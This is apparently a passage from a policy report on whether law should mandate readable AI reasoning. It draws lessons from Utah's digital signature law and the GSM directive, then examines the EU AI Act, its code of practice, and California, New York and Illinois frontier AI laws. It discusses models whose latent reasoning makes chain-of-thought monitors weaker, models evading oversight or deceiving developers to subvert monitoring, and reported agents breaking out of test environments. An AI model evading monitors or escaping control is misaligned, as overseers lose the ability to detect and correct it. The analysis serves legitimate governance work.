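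The few available figures on the Act's use are low. No certification authority had qualified by November 1995, although the law was then only months old. Ten years later, Windley (2005), a former chief information officer of the state, wrote in *Erasing the Digital Signature Law* that nobody was using it. He wanted Utah to act as a certification authority itself and issue a digital signature with every driving licence, which suggests that he saw the main obstacle as getting certificates to people rather than the cryptography. The Utah Legislature had already moved in the opposite direction in its *Amendments to Digital Signature Act* (2000), which changed "shall" to "may" in the provision that had required a state agency to be a certification authority.

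By then, neutral laws had overtaken the Act. UNCITRAL, the United Nations body for international trade law, had published a Model Law on Electronic Commerce in 1996 for countries to copy. Under its Article 7, an electronic method counts as a signature if it identifies the person, shows that the person approves the content, and is as reliable as the purpose requires. In 2000 Utah adopted its own version of the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act*, a model statute for US states. That year Congress also passed the E-SIGN Act, which bars denying a signature legal effect solely because it is electronic. Both statutes accept any electronic sound, symbol or process that a person adopts with the intention of signing, so a typed name can be enough.

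The E-SIGN Act also requires any state that departs from the Act's main rule to either adopt the uniform act or use requirements that give no specific technology greater legal status. Utah's 1995 law gave greater status to certificates from licensed authorities, so its legal footing became doubtful as well. Congress could use a similar clause to stop states from prescribing how an AI model reasons.

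UNCITRAL's second attempt, the 2001 Model Law on Electronic Signatures, was meant to restore some of the certainty that Utah had wanted. Article 3 requires equal treatment of signature methods, while Article 6 lists properties that make a method count as reliable, such as the signer's sole control over the signing data and a way to detect later changes. Public-key signatures fit that list well, but other methods can also meet it.

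Utah's governor signed the repeal on 10 March 2006 and it took effect on 1 May, according to the National Notary Association's *UT Senate Bill 20*. Although hardly anyone had used the technology, references to it appeared throughout the state's code. The Utah Legislature's *S.B. 20*, as introduced, struck out 29 sections of the Act and amended 12 sections elsewhere, including provisions on nonprofit corporations, limited liability companies and controlled substances.

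### Several aims under one name

Technology neutrality became a formal principle of EU telecoms law in 2002, but the exclusive reservation for GSM remained in force for another seven years. Kamecke and Koerber (2008) interpret the principle to mean that the market, not the state, should decide which technologies succeed. They add that only an economic analysis of a measure's effects can show whether it is neutral, and the wording of the GSM Directive supports this claim. The principle has since spread well beyond telecoms, and the Commission presented the EU's AI Act as technology neutral.

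Koops (2006), in *Should ICT Regulation Be Technology-Neutral?*, separates four aims that lawmakers may have when they invoke neutrality. They may want to regulate the effects of behaviour rather than the means, to treat online and offline activity alike, to avoid discriminating between technologies with the same effect, or to write a law that will last. One rule can serve some of these aims and fail others. Suppose a regulator required developers to show that monitors catch sabotage, and only models with a readable chain of thought could pass. The rule would regulate an effect and might last for decades, but it would exclude latent reasoning for as long as nobody could read it.

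Reed (2007), in *Taking Sides on Technology Neutrality*, asks whether neutrality is as desirable as "motherhood and apple pie", and distinguishes three meanings of the term. A technology-indifferent law, such as a law against fraud, applies in the same way whatever technology people use. An implementation-neutral law covers one kind of technology but doesn't favour any version of it. A potentially neutral law favours one version today, but makers of other versions could adapt them to comply. On this scheme, a rule on monitoring could at best be implementation-neutral, because it applies only to AI models. A rule that accepted readable text, or anything else an overseer could read equally well, would be potentially neutral.

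Greenberg, in *Rethinking Technology Neutrality*, disputes the claim that neutral laws last longer. His case study is US copyright law, which since 1976 has protected works in any medium "now known or later developed". Congress has nonetheless revised the law many times, and courts have applied it inconsistently to technologies that do much the same thing. Linford (2016), in *Improving Technology Neutrality through Compulsory Licensing*, sets out Greenberg's four reasons:

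- Legislators cannot predict what it will cost to apply an old rule to a new technology.
- Broad wording leaves a wide zone in which nobody knows whether the law applies, and legislators are slow to clarify it because they assume that a neutral law needs no updating.
- Judges disagree about which features of a technology matter. Napster, Aimster and Grokster all let people download music without paying, but courts found different grounds for liability because the systems had different designs.
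- Equal treatment of old and new technologies can protect the incumbents whose business the law grew up around.

Greenberg also warns that a durable law can lock in the values of the legislature that passed it, even after public opinion has changed. He would have Congress write rules for known categories of technology and let courts and an expert agency decide whether a new technology is equivalent to one of them. Linford accepts most of Greenberg's account of the problem but doubts his solution, because courts would have to compare each new technology with several narrow categories and would face several vague boundaries instead of one.

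An outcome requirement for AI would also have vague boundaries. Suppose it required tests of a monitor with access to "the model's records", and a second program translated the model's internal vectors into English. A court would have to decide whether the translation is a record of the model's reasoning or only a guess about it.

### What naming natural language would buy

A rule that names a technology is easy to follow. Maxwell (2015), in *Technology Neutrality in Internet, Telecoms and Data Protection Regulation*, observes that a company required to install a particular component knows what to do, whereas a performance standard may leave it unsure which technology will produce the required result. Small companies suffer most from this uncertainty. Some neutral regulations therefore give examples of technologies that will satisfy the standard. A rule that names a component is also easier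 to enforce, because an inspector can check that the component is there without measuring how well it works.

A mandate for natural-language reasoning would have little of this advantage. GSM had a published specification, and a digital signature either passes its check or fails. "Reasoning in natural language" has no comparable test, and GPT-6 Astra's lines about sunlight on a desk were good English. A ban on feeding hidden states back into the model, or a cap on the number of loops, would be closer to a technical specification, but an inspector would need access to the architecture to check it.

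The case for coordination applies better to AI, because a mandate could give developers the assurance about their competitors that Davies and Bearman found missing, much as the reserved band reassured investors in the 1990s. This differs from the benefit GSM users got from coordination, since their phones became more useful as more countries adopted GSM. One company's readable model gains little when a rival's model is readable too. Assurance is therefore the best argument the GSM case offers for naming natural language, though a mandate could reassure developers only about competitors that the law reaches.

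### What it could lock in

A design mandate would exclude rival technologies more completely than either older law did. UMTS operators could build at 2,100 MHz, at greater cost, and people in Utah could sign documents in other ways. Under the mandate, a developer whose best model reasoned in vectors could not lawfully deploy it anywhere in the jurisdiction. The mandate might also reduce the incentive to develop tools for reading vectors, since nobody could sell a model that needed them. Europe could draw on CDMA for its 3G standard because operators elsewhere had been free to build CDMA networks. If the countries with the leading AI companies all adopted the same mandate, there would be less outside experience to draw on.

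Amending the GSM Directive was slow, and a similar delay would matter more for AI, which changes faster than phone networks did. A legislature that took three years to amend a rule about reasoning could be several generations of models behind when it finished.

In other respects, the cases are poor comparisons for a reasoning mandate. Utah's law failed because few people took up an optional benefit, while a mandate would be compulsory and would preserve something developers already do. Neither law restrained a dangerous product. When the EU opened the 900 MHz band, it had to protect GSM users from interference, but it gave up no safeguard against sabotage or loss of control. Repealing a reasoning mandate too early could remove a protection people still needed, so that danger must be weighed against the harm of lock-in.

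### Expiry dates, reviews and exemptions

Legislators who expect a technology to become obsolete can include a sunset clause, which makes a rule expire on a fixed date unless the legislature renews it, or a review clause, which requires someone to reassess the rule by a certain date but leaves it in force. The GSM Directive had a weak review clause. It required the Commission to report once on implementation, by the end of 1996, but not to reconsider the reservation. The report was due before European regulators began studying UMTS in 1997.

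If a sunset clause had set the exclusive reservation to expire in 2007, the later quarrel in Brussels would have held up its renewal, and the band would have opened by default. But investors would have had less assurance at the start. A sunset clause is also riskier for a safety rule, because a similar quarrel could let the protection lapse while models still need monitoring. A legislature should choose a sunset clause if it fears an obsolete rule more than a gap in protection, and a strict review if it fears the gap more.

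Koops's suggestions for making law more neutral include sunset clauses and multi-level legislation, in which a statute sets the aim and lower-level rules supply the technical detail. The EU moved towards multi-level legislation in 2009. This approach makes rules quicker to update, but elected legislators give up some control over choices that may be political.

A mandate for readable reasoning could combine an expiry date with an exemption. As an illustration:

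> This requirement expires after two years unless the legislature renews it. A developer is exempt if it shows the regulator that overseers can monitor its model at least as well as they could monitor a comparable model that reasons in readable text.

The exemption puts the burden of proof on the developer of the new design, as did the condition Europe set for newcomers to the 900 MHz band. European engineers could meet that burden by measuring interference between GSM and UMTS and working out how far apart the signals had to be. Developers of latent reasoning models don't yet have an equally accepted measurement.

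## What the EU AI Act and its code of practice ask about a model's reasoning

The European Union enacted its AI Act in 2024. The Act regulates AI systems by their use and AI models by their capability. It does not require models to reason in words. Only a voluntary code of practice that accompanies the Act mentions chains of thought. Under the code, developers promise to tell the EU's regulator about changes that could weaken their safety measures.

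### What the Act's articles cover

The Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions, content or decisions. This definition covers a model whether it infers in English or in vectors, so a developer cannot leave the Act's scope by changing how its model reasons.

Articles 13 and 14 come closest to requiring intelligible reasoning. They apply to high-risk AI systems, which include many systems for recruitment, credit scoring and law enforcement. Article 13 requires a provider (the company that develops a system and puts it on the market) to make the system transparent enough for its customers to interpret the output and use it properly. Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that a person can monitor it, interpret its output correctly, override it and stop it.

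Both articles concern the output more than the reasoning behind it. A bank that scores loan applicants with an AI system needs to know how accurate the scores are and which facts about an applicant mattered most. The provider could estimate which facts mattered most by changing one at a time and seeing how the score changes, whether the model reasons in text or in vectors. A readable CoT might not be enough, because it can be unfaithful, as Astra's was on some health questions. Article 14 refers only to available tools for interpreting the output, so a provider could argue that it need not supply a tool for reading latent reasoning if nobody has built one.

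The Act covers frontier models in a chapter on general-purpose AI, separate from its rules on high-risk systems. A frontier model is not a high-risk system in itself, though a company can use one to build such a system. Article 53 requires providers to keep technical documentation for the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules. Annex XI lists the contents, which include the model's architecture, its number of parameters, and the key design choices with the reasons for them. A switch to recurrent depth or continuous thought is a key design choice, so the provider would have to document it.

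Article 55 adds duties for providers of models with systemic risk, roughly those as capable as the most advanced models. These providers must assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, protect the models from theft, and evaluate them, including by adversarial testing. The article leaves the methods open, but if a provider controls a risk by reading its model's CoT and the CoT becomes less informative, the provider must still mitigate the risk in some other way. This is the closest the Act comes to an outcome requirement for monitoring.

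### Which duties apply now

| Provision | What it means for reasoning | Application |
|---|---|---|
| Article 3, definition of an AI system | Covers reasoning in any form | Since 2 February 2025 |
| Articles 13 and 14 | People must be able to interpret and oversee high-risk systems | From 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for systems inside products |
| Article 53 and Annex XI | Providers document architecture and design choices | Since 2 August 2025 |
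| Article 55 | Providers of the most capable models assess and mitigate systemic risks | Since 2 August 2025 |
| Articles 91 to 93 and 101 | The Commission can demand documents, evaluate models, order measures and impose fines | Since 2 August 2026 |

The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, an amending regulation known as the AI Omnibus entered into force, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. It set the later dates in the table. Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* gives those dates in full. The Omnibus also expanded the AI Office's role in enforcement, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

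The timetable for the rules on general-purpose models did not change. The rules took effect in August 2025, but the Commission had to wait a year before enforcing them, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. A model released today must comply at once, so Articles 53 and 55 are the provisions that matter for a new frontier model.

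### What signing the code commits a developer to

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models are broad, and the code of practice gives developers a detailed way to meet them. The AI Office published the code on 10 July 2025. Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act* (2025) describes it as a voluntary tool prepared by independent experts. A developer that does not sign must show compliance by other means. Following the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance either, according to Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), who chaired the drafting of the safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*.

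A signatory to the chapter writes a safety framework explaining how it will judge whether a model's risks are acceptable. It then assesses each new model against the framework and sends the AI Office a Model Report by the time the model goes on the market. The report must justify the decision to release the model, describe the conditions under which that justification would fail, and give the results of the relevant evaluations, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each. It must also describe the safety measures and their limitations, include any reports by outside evaluators, and outline the model's planned development over the next six months.

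Samwald and colleagues mention chains of thought in several places:

- In the Model Report, a developer should include information that helps the AI Office judge whether safety measures still work, "e.g. if the model's chain-of-thought is less legible by humans".
- After release, outside evaluators must have free access to the model's CoTs, "if available".
- Examples of safety measures include removing training data that might teach a model to write unfaithful CoTs, and new techniques for making CoT reasoning transparent.
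- Evaluators can support their results with reasoning traces that they can read and that represent the model's inner workings.

The chapter does not mention latent reasoning, but it calls for a summary of any novel architecture that materially improves capabilities or computational efficiency. That would cover a looped model that outperformed its predecessors. The reason for this item is that a new architecture could change the level of risk across the industry. A developer could answer it fully without discussing whether anyone can follow the model's reasoning.

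The item on legibility is also narrower than the problem it addresses. Gemini 4 Argon and Astra both became harder to monitor while their reasoning stayed largely legible, so their developers might have little to report under a literal reading of the item. But the item is only one example of a wider category, information about whether safety measures work. OpenAI acknowledges in its *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* that Astra-class models could evade its CoT monitors under adversarial conditions, and that finding belongs in a Model Report even if the reasoning is legible.

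### A move from readable to latent reasoning

If a signatory sells a model that reasons in text and plans a successor that will reason mostly in continuous thoughts, the code would affect the project well before release. The developer must reassess its safety framework if it has reason to believe that a change in how it builds models, or in how well its safety measures work, will materially undermine the framework. It must also assess the risk of losing control of the model, one of four risks that every signatory must consider. Samwald and colleagues list the ability to evade human oversight and a lack of transparency among the possible sources of risk.

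The code lets developers do less work on a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. To use this provision, the developer must not know of any difference in architecture or other characteristics that could foreseeably cause a material increase in risk, so the successor would be unlikely to qualify. It would probably need a full assessment, including tests of whether monitoring still worked if the model tried to defeat it.

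The Model Report would then have to describe the new architecture in general terms, explain how it differs from the developer's other models, and cover the loss of readable reasoning if the developer's safety measures depended on it. If the AI Office considers the developer to be acting in good faith, the developer can submit the full report up to 15 business days late but must still send an interim version without delay. The interim version has to contain the justification for release and the section that includes chain-of-thought legibility, so the developer could not use the extension to withhold that information. The developer has to provide a detailed description of the architecture only if the AI Office requests it.

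After release, a developer must update its Model Report when something materially undermines its case for releasing the model. Examples include an increase in the computation the model uses when it runs. Extra loops in a looped model are such an increase. If OpenAI raised Astra's recurrence far enough to undermine its safety case, as Shlegeris feared it might, the company would have to finish a new assessment and report before the change reached the European market. The developer makes the initial judgement about whether the change is material.

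The code would work less well for outside evaluators, whose right to see CoTs helps them little if a model produces hardly any. TNW makes a similar point about the random samples, which would contain only inputs and outputs once the model stopped reasoning in text. The code also allows for access to a model's internal activations where appropriate, but evaluators would need some way to interpret them. Incident reports would be harder to write too, because a developer has to analyse the root cause of a serious incident and would have less evidence if the model had left no written record of its plan.

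Most of this information stays with the regulator. Signatories publish summaries only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they can remove sensitive commercial information. OpenAI is a full signatory, so it had to describe Astra's architecture to the AI Office once it put the model on the European market. The AI Office may therefore already know whether Astra uses recurrent depth, which OpenAI has not confirmed publicly.

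### Whether anything could stop the release

A signatory promises to release a model only if it finds the systemic risks acceptable. It sets its own criteria for that decision, but must justify them to the AI Office and leave a safety margin in case its safety measures fail. If a model's reasoning stopped being readable, a developer whose framework treated readable reasoning as essential would have to find a substitute or hold the model back, while one that relied on the model's good behaviour, with monitoring as a second layer, could report the loss and release the model. OpenAI justified Astra's release in much the same way as this second developer would.

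Martino Lena (2026) identifies this as a general weakness in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*. Providers decide what "safe" means, which evaluations are conclusive and when to stop testing, and no rule requires them to disclose that they made these choices. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make such choices visible without dictating them. For latent reasoning, the relevant choice would be how much monitorability a developer is willing to lose, which OpenAI has so far described only as a "limit".

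The AI Office does not have to approve a model before its release, but the Commission can intervene whether or not the developer signed the code. It can demand documents under Article 91 and run its own evaluation under Article 92, for which it can request access to the model and its source code. That access could let it test Astra with fewer loops, which outsiders cannot do. Under Article 93 it can require a provider to reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw it. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

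Under Article 93, the Commission can order a provider to reduce a risk only if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk. A fall in monitorability means that overseers have less evidence, but a provider would argue that this doesn't show the model is dangerous. The Commission would have a stronger case if the model had also caused incidents that its monitors missed.

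The AI Office began using its powers quickly. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, it sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, with extra questions on Article 55 for the providers of the most capable models. By late November, the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic about their recent safety incidents. It also wanted information about reports that new frontier models were becoming harder to monitor, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). Enforcement therefore already covers monitorability, even though the Act contains no rule about it.

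The Commission is preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic that could open in December or January, according to Bloomberg reporting summarised in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The investigations concern AI agents that broke out of test environments and attacked other organisations. The Act exempts research, and legal experts have questioned whether it covers incidents during testing. The same exemption could prevent the AI Office from investigating a latent reasoning prototype that had not left the laboratory. Redwood Research's proposal would cover such a prototype.

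Even with full powers, the AI Office depends heavily on what companies tell it. Uuk describes an open letter in which three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations. They asked the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations.

### The dispute over neutrality

Scholars and think tanks disagree about whether the Act is as technology-neutral as the Commission said it was, and whether it should be. The main question is whether it favours some kinds of AI over others.

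Ojanen (2025), in *Technology neutrality as a way to future proof regulation*, analysed the Act and the policy documents from its drafting to see whether neutrality would help it stay effective as technology changed. Much of the earlier literature had focused on how neutrality benefits innovation. Ojanen finds that departures from neutrality improved the Act's scope and made it more future-proof. One example is the chapter on general-purpose models, which was not in the Commission's 2021 proposal. That proposal sorted AI systems mainly by their use. Without the chapter, the Act would have no systemic-risk duties for developers of frontier models.

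Ojanen also observes that a goal such as explainable AI may conflict with pure neutrality. Some techniques are easier to explain than others, so a rule that demands explanations favours them even if it names none. A rule requiring readable reasoning would have the same effect. On Ojanen's account, this need not count against the rule, because a neutral law can miss a risk that comes from one kind of technology. But that doesn't show that any particular departure from neutrality will still suit later technology, and adding a category of model to a law is a smaller departure than prescribing how models in that category must work.

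The Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), a Brussels think tank, is more worried about such departures. CERRE's *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality* (2025) warns that the Act's compute thresholds, which sort models by the amount of computation used to train them, could lock in particular technologies and business models. Amazon and Microsoft were among the members that gave the project support or input, although CERRE states that its research is independent and that the views are the authors' own. The warning has a sound basis whether or not that support influenced it, because a company near a threshold has a reason to choose a design that keeps it on the side with fewer obligations.

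The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank in Washington, argued in 2023 that the Act should have targeted uninterpretable systems. Whether the law applied would then have depended on whether people could read a model's reasoning. Developers would have had a strong incentive to build models that people could understand, and a move to latent reasoning would have brought a model within the law. But an interpretable system can still do harm. The boundary would also have been hard to apply to frontier models. They all do some of their reasoning outside the text, so a court would have had to decide whether a chain of thought made the whole model interpretable.

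Other critics doubt that the Act can keep up in any form. *The Future-Proof Fantasy of AI Regulation* argues that AI develops through emergent properties that nobody can predict, while the EU drafts rules as if progress were linear. In *Is the EU AI Act future proof?*, Defossez and Napier (2026) object that the Act's static categories encourage companies to arrange their affairs around the boundaries, and that its enforcement reacts to problems after they appear. The objection to static categories would also apply to a legal line between readable and latent reasoning.

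### A threshold that ages

The compute threshold shows how a technical measure in a statute can drift away from its purpose. Legislators wanted to single out the models with the most advanced capabilities, which are hard to measure. They chose training compute as a proxy, because developers can estimate it in advance and it tends to rise with capability. Under Article 51, the Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. For an ordinary transformer, a common estimate is

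C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the training compute, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens in the training data. A model with 60 billion parameters that trains on 10 trillion tokens needs about 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, well below the threshold.

Better methods weaken the link between compute and capability. If the compute needed for a given level of performance halved every year, a model as capable as one that took 10²⁵ FLOP to train in 2023 would need an eighth as much in 2026 and fall below the threshold. Companies are also spending more on training, so more models exceed it. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would probably pass the threshold within months. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update it, but the Commission had not committed to doing so.

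People who agree that the threshold is out of date can still disagree about whether to raise or lower it. The Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, which implies that the threshold should rise as those models improve. But a model that was dangerous in 2023 is no less dangerous because better ones now exist, and a legislator concerned with absolute danger might want to lower the threshold as training becomes more efficient.

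Looping complicates the calculation itself. Suppose the same 60 billion parameters consist of 20 billion in the opening and closing layers and 40 billion in a core block that runs four times per token during training. If the training process works back through every loop, the core counts four times:

C ≈ 6 × (20 billion + 4 × 40 billion) × 10 trillion ≈ 1.08 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The looped model is now above the threshold, with no more parameters or data than before. Running it later with 32 loops instead of four takes about seven times as much computation per token but doesn't change its training compute. The threshold therefore doesn't account for one of the main ways a looped model can become more capable after training. The *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, published by the Commission's research centre, covers the difficulty of measuring compute for complex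 architectures, ways to verify developers' figures, and ways to keep the thresholds current.

A lower threshold, which helps to decide whether a model counts as general-purpose, changed before it took effect. The Commission's 2025 working paper suggested about 10²² FLOP, according to Orrick's comparison of the drafts, *EU Commission* (2025). The final guidelines that July raised it to 10²³. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* reports that the research group Epoch AI had already identified at least 201 models at that level, and another 126 that might exceed it. The Commission could make the change easily because the figure was in its guidelines and not in the Act.

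*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2024) recommends using training compute to decide which models get closer scrutiny, because compute does not measure how harmful a model is. The Act largely follows this approach. The provider of a model above the threshold can argue that the model does not present systemic risks, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as one that does. A limit on the number of loops, or on any other measure of unwritten reasoning, would need similar exceptions. It would do less damage as a trigger for investigation than as a ban, because an outdated ban keeps safe products off the market, while an outdated trigger wastes regulators' time or misses some models.

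### Adding a reasoning requirement without reopening the Act

Revising the code would be the easiest route. The experts who draft it could turn the example about CoT legibility into a fixed item, ask for results from standard monitorability tests, and explicitly cover latent reasoning. They could also require a developer that gives up readable reasoning to show that another form of monitoring works as well. Samwald and colleagues already recognise alternative methods that achieve equal or better safety outcomes. But the code is voluntary, so developers that disliked the new terms could comply with the Act in another way.

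Harmonised standards would carry more legal weight. The Commission asks Europe's standards bodies to write them, and a company that follows one is legally presumed to comply with the duties that standard covers. A standard could supply the detail an outcome requirement needs by specifying how to test a monitor and what score it must reach. Companies could still show compliance in other ways. They also have a large say in what such standards contain. MLex's *Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI* reports that leading developers, including Google DeepMind and Anthropic, want industry-led safety standards.

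The Commission can change the less essential parts of a law through delegated acts, which bind every provider but which Parliament or the Council can block within a few months. Article 51 lets the Commission change the compute threshold and add other indicators of high-impact capabilities. Article 53 lets it amend Annex XI as technology develops, so it could require every provider of a general-purpose model to document how much reasoning the model can do between readable steps. The current Act therefore allows the Commission to make providers disclose this information to the AI Office, but making it public would probably need further legislation.

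The Commission could not ban latent reasoning by amending Annex XI, because its powers over that annex cover only what providers document, and EU law reserves the essential elements of an act for Parliament and the Council. It could restrict a single dangerous model under Article 93, but it could not use that power to prohibit a whole architecture in advance.

The legislature would have to amend the Act to impose a design mandate. That could take less time than opening the GSM band did. The Commission proposed the AI Omnibus on 19 November 2025, and it was in force about eight months later. White & Case describe the Omnibus as mostly delaying or easing companies' duties, which may have made agreement easier, but it also added new prohibited practices.

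## What the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois reach

The frontier AI laws passed by California, New York and Illinois do not mention chains of thought, monitorability or latent reasoning. They require large developers to publish their own safety rules, follow them, and report serious incidents. A developer could switch from readable to latent reasoning without permission from any of these states, and the information it would have to give them about the switch would depend largely on what it had promised earlier.

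### Who the laws cover and what they require

California's SB 53 passed in September 2025 and took effect in January 2026. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. This threshold is ten times the EU's, so the looped model in the EU example would fall well outside California's law. Most of the duties apply only to large frontier developers, which have more than $500 million in annual revenue.

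A large developer must write, publish and comply with a framework that describes how it handles catastrophic risk. The Act defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. The definition covers only harm that the model contributes to by giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading its developer's or user's control. Readable reasoning matters most for the last two, because a monitor might see the plan before the model acts on it. The framework must also cover the developer's internal use of its models, including the risk of a model "circumventing oversight mechanisms".

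In its analysis, the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee noted that the bill sets no particular standards for these disclosures. Each developer therefore decides whether its framework includes reading the model's reasoning.

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 but objected that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The legislature rewrote it along the lines of California's law, and she signed the final version on 27 March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Illinois followed in July with SB 315. Unlike the other two states' laws, it requires an annual independent audit, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate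 Frontier AI* (2026).

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 2028 |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after a reasonable belief | 72 hours after a reasonable belief |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year |
| Registration with the state | No | Every two years | Every year |
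| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

### What a developer would have to tell the states

Suppose a large developer has promised in its framework that a monitor will read its model's chain of thought during risky work, but its next model will reason in vectors instead of text. All three laws require the company to comply with its own framework, so it cannot drop the monitor while the promise remains. But it can rewrite the framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days of the change. The public might learn of the change after the new model is already running, and no authority has to accept the justification. If the company had promised only "appropriate monitoring", it might not need to rewrite the framework at all. The laws give developers a reason to keep their promises vague.

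When it releases the model, the developer must publish a transparency report. The report's required items include the release date, the languages the model supports and its intended uses, but not its architecture. Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. If an earlier assessment relied on readable reasoning, an honest summary for the new model should reflect the loss of that reasoning. A materially misleading statement about catastrophic risk breaks the law unless the developer made it reasonably and in good faith. A system card can serve as the transparency report. OpenAI's card for Astra gave far more detail on monitorability than any of these laws expressly requires, and a company could comply while disclosing much less.

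The laws also cover some models that never go on sale. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, a large developer must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The summary could cover a latent reasoning model used inside the company, which the EU's research exemption might place outside the AI Office's authority. But it covers only what the developer chose to assess, and it need not describe the model's architecture.

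Incident reporting helps least. None of the three laws counts a loss of readable reasoning as an incident. Developers must report a model that deceives them to subvert monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows materially increased catastrophic risk. The deadline starts to run only when the developer discovers the incident or knows enough to believe that it happened. If nobody can read a model's reasoning, its developer may never learn enough for the deadline to start.

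A related weakness is that the three laws don't specify what investigation should follow an incident report or what evidence developers must keep (LaRoche, 2026, *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*). The saved chain of thought is an obvious place to start when a model reasons in text, but investigators of a latent reasoning model might need its internal vectors from the time of the incident. A developer that had not saved those vectors would have broken no rule.

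None of the three laws lets an authority block a release or order a design change. Each state's attorney general can sue over missing or misleading documents, unreported incidents and broken commitments. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, a $1 million penalty is 0.2 per cent of that revenue, far below the EU's maximum.

An attorney general also needs a way to find out about violations. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that California has no systematic way to verify compliance and must rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. SB 53's new whistleblower protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so they might not cover an engineer who knew how many loops a model ran.

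From 2028, Illinois will have a better source of information. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor gets all the material reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents. The auditor could discover that a company had stopped monitoring reasoning despite promising to do it. But the auditor checks compliance with the law's requirements, so it has no mandate to decide whether giving up readable reasoning was acceptable.

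### What trade secrecy can hide

All three laws let developers redact trade secrets from the documents they publish. The developer must describe the character of the redaction and the reason for it, as far as it can without revealing the secret, and keep the unredacted version for five years. *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem* (Hattingh, 2025) explains that almost any information can qualify as a trade secret if a company keeps it secret and the secrecy gives it commercial value. Architecture can qualify, and so can the fact that a company is pursuing a particular capability. A developer could therefore disclose that a new design had changed its risk assessment but redact the description of the design.

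Hattingh's main objection, made before the bills became law, still applies. A company can redact anything that is arguably a trade secret, because nobody tests the claim unless it reaches a court. New York's draft would at least have let the attorney general ask for the unredacted framework. The final text in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) contains no such right, though it lets a new state office consider requiring developers to submit their frameworks. In Illinois the auditor sees everything, but the state receives a redacted copy of the audit report. Hattingh doubted that auditors chosen by the developer would have the interest or expertise to challenge questionable redactions.

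Martinez (2025) points out that California's right to redact covers only published documents, not confidential filings. She sees this as a risk for developers that hold other companies' secrets under contract. A developer could not use that right to redact its architecture from an incident report to the state. But SB 53 doesn't require the report to describe the architecture, and the report is exempt from public records requests.

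Hattingh proposes that developers should lose the right to redact a trade secret when the public needs the information to understand a catastrophic risk, and that the state should be able to contest redactions. He wants states to act early because the Takings Clause of the US Constitution requires compensation when the government takes private property. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that it would be a taking if the federal environmental regulator published pesticide data that Monsanto had submitted under a promise of secrecy. The Court did not forbid publication, because Monsanto could seek compensation. Publishing data that Monsanto submitted after the law changed would not be a taking. In 2002 a federal appeals court went further and protected tobacco companies' ingredient lists even though there had been no explicit promise of secrecy, because the law had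 traditionally let the companies keep the lists secret. If states let AI companies redact their architectures for years, the companies will have a stronger claim against a later law that makes them publish those details.

### Carnegie's advice on implementation

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), published by the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, is the fullest study of how to put SB 53 into practice. It describes a bargain in which companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while the government checks their claims. The paper justifies this bargain on the grounds that lawmakers may entrench policies that don't work if they act too early, or leave society exposed if they wait. This is the lock-in problem again, and it is a reason to collect data on monitorability before telling developers how to build their models.

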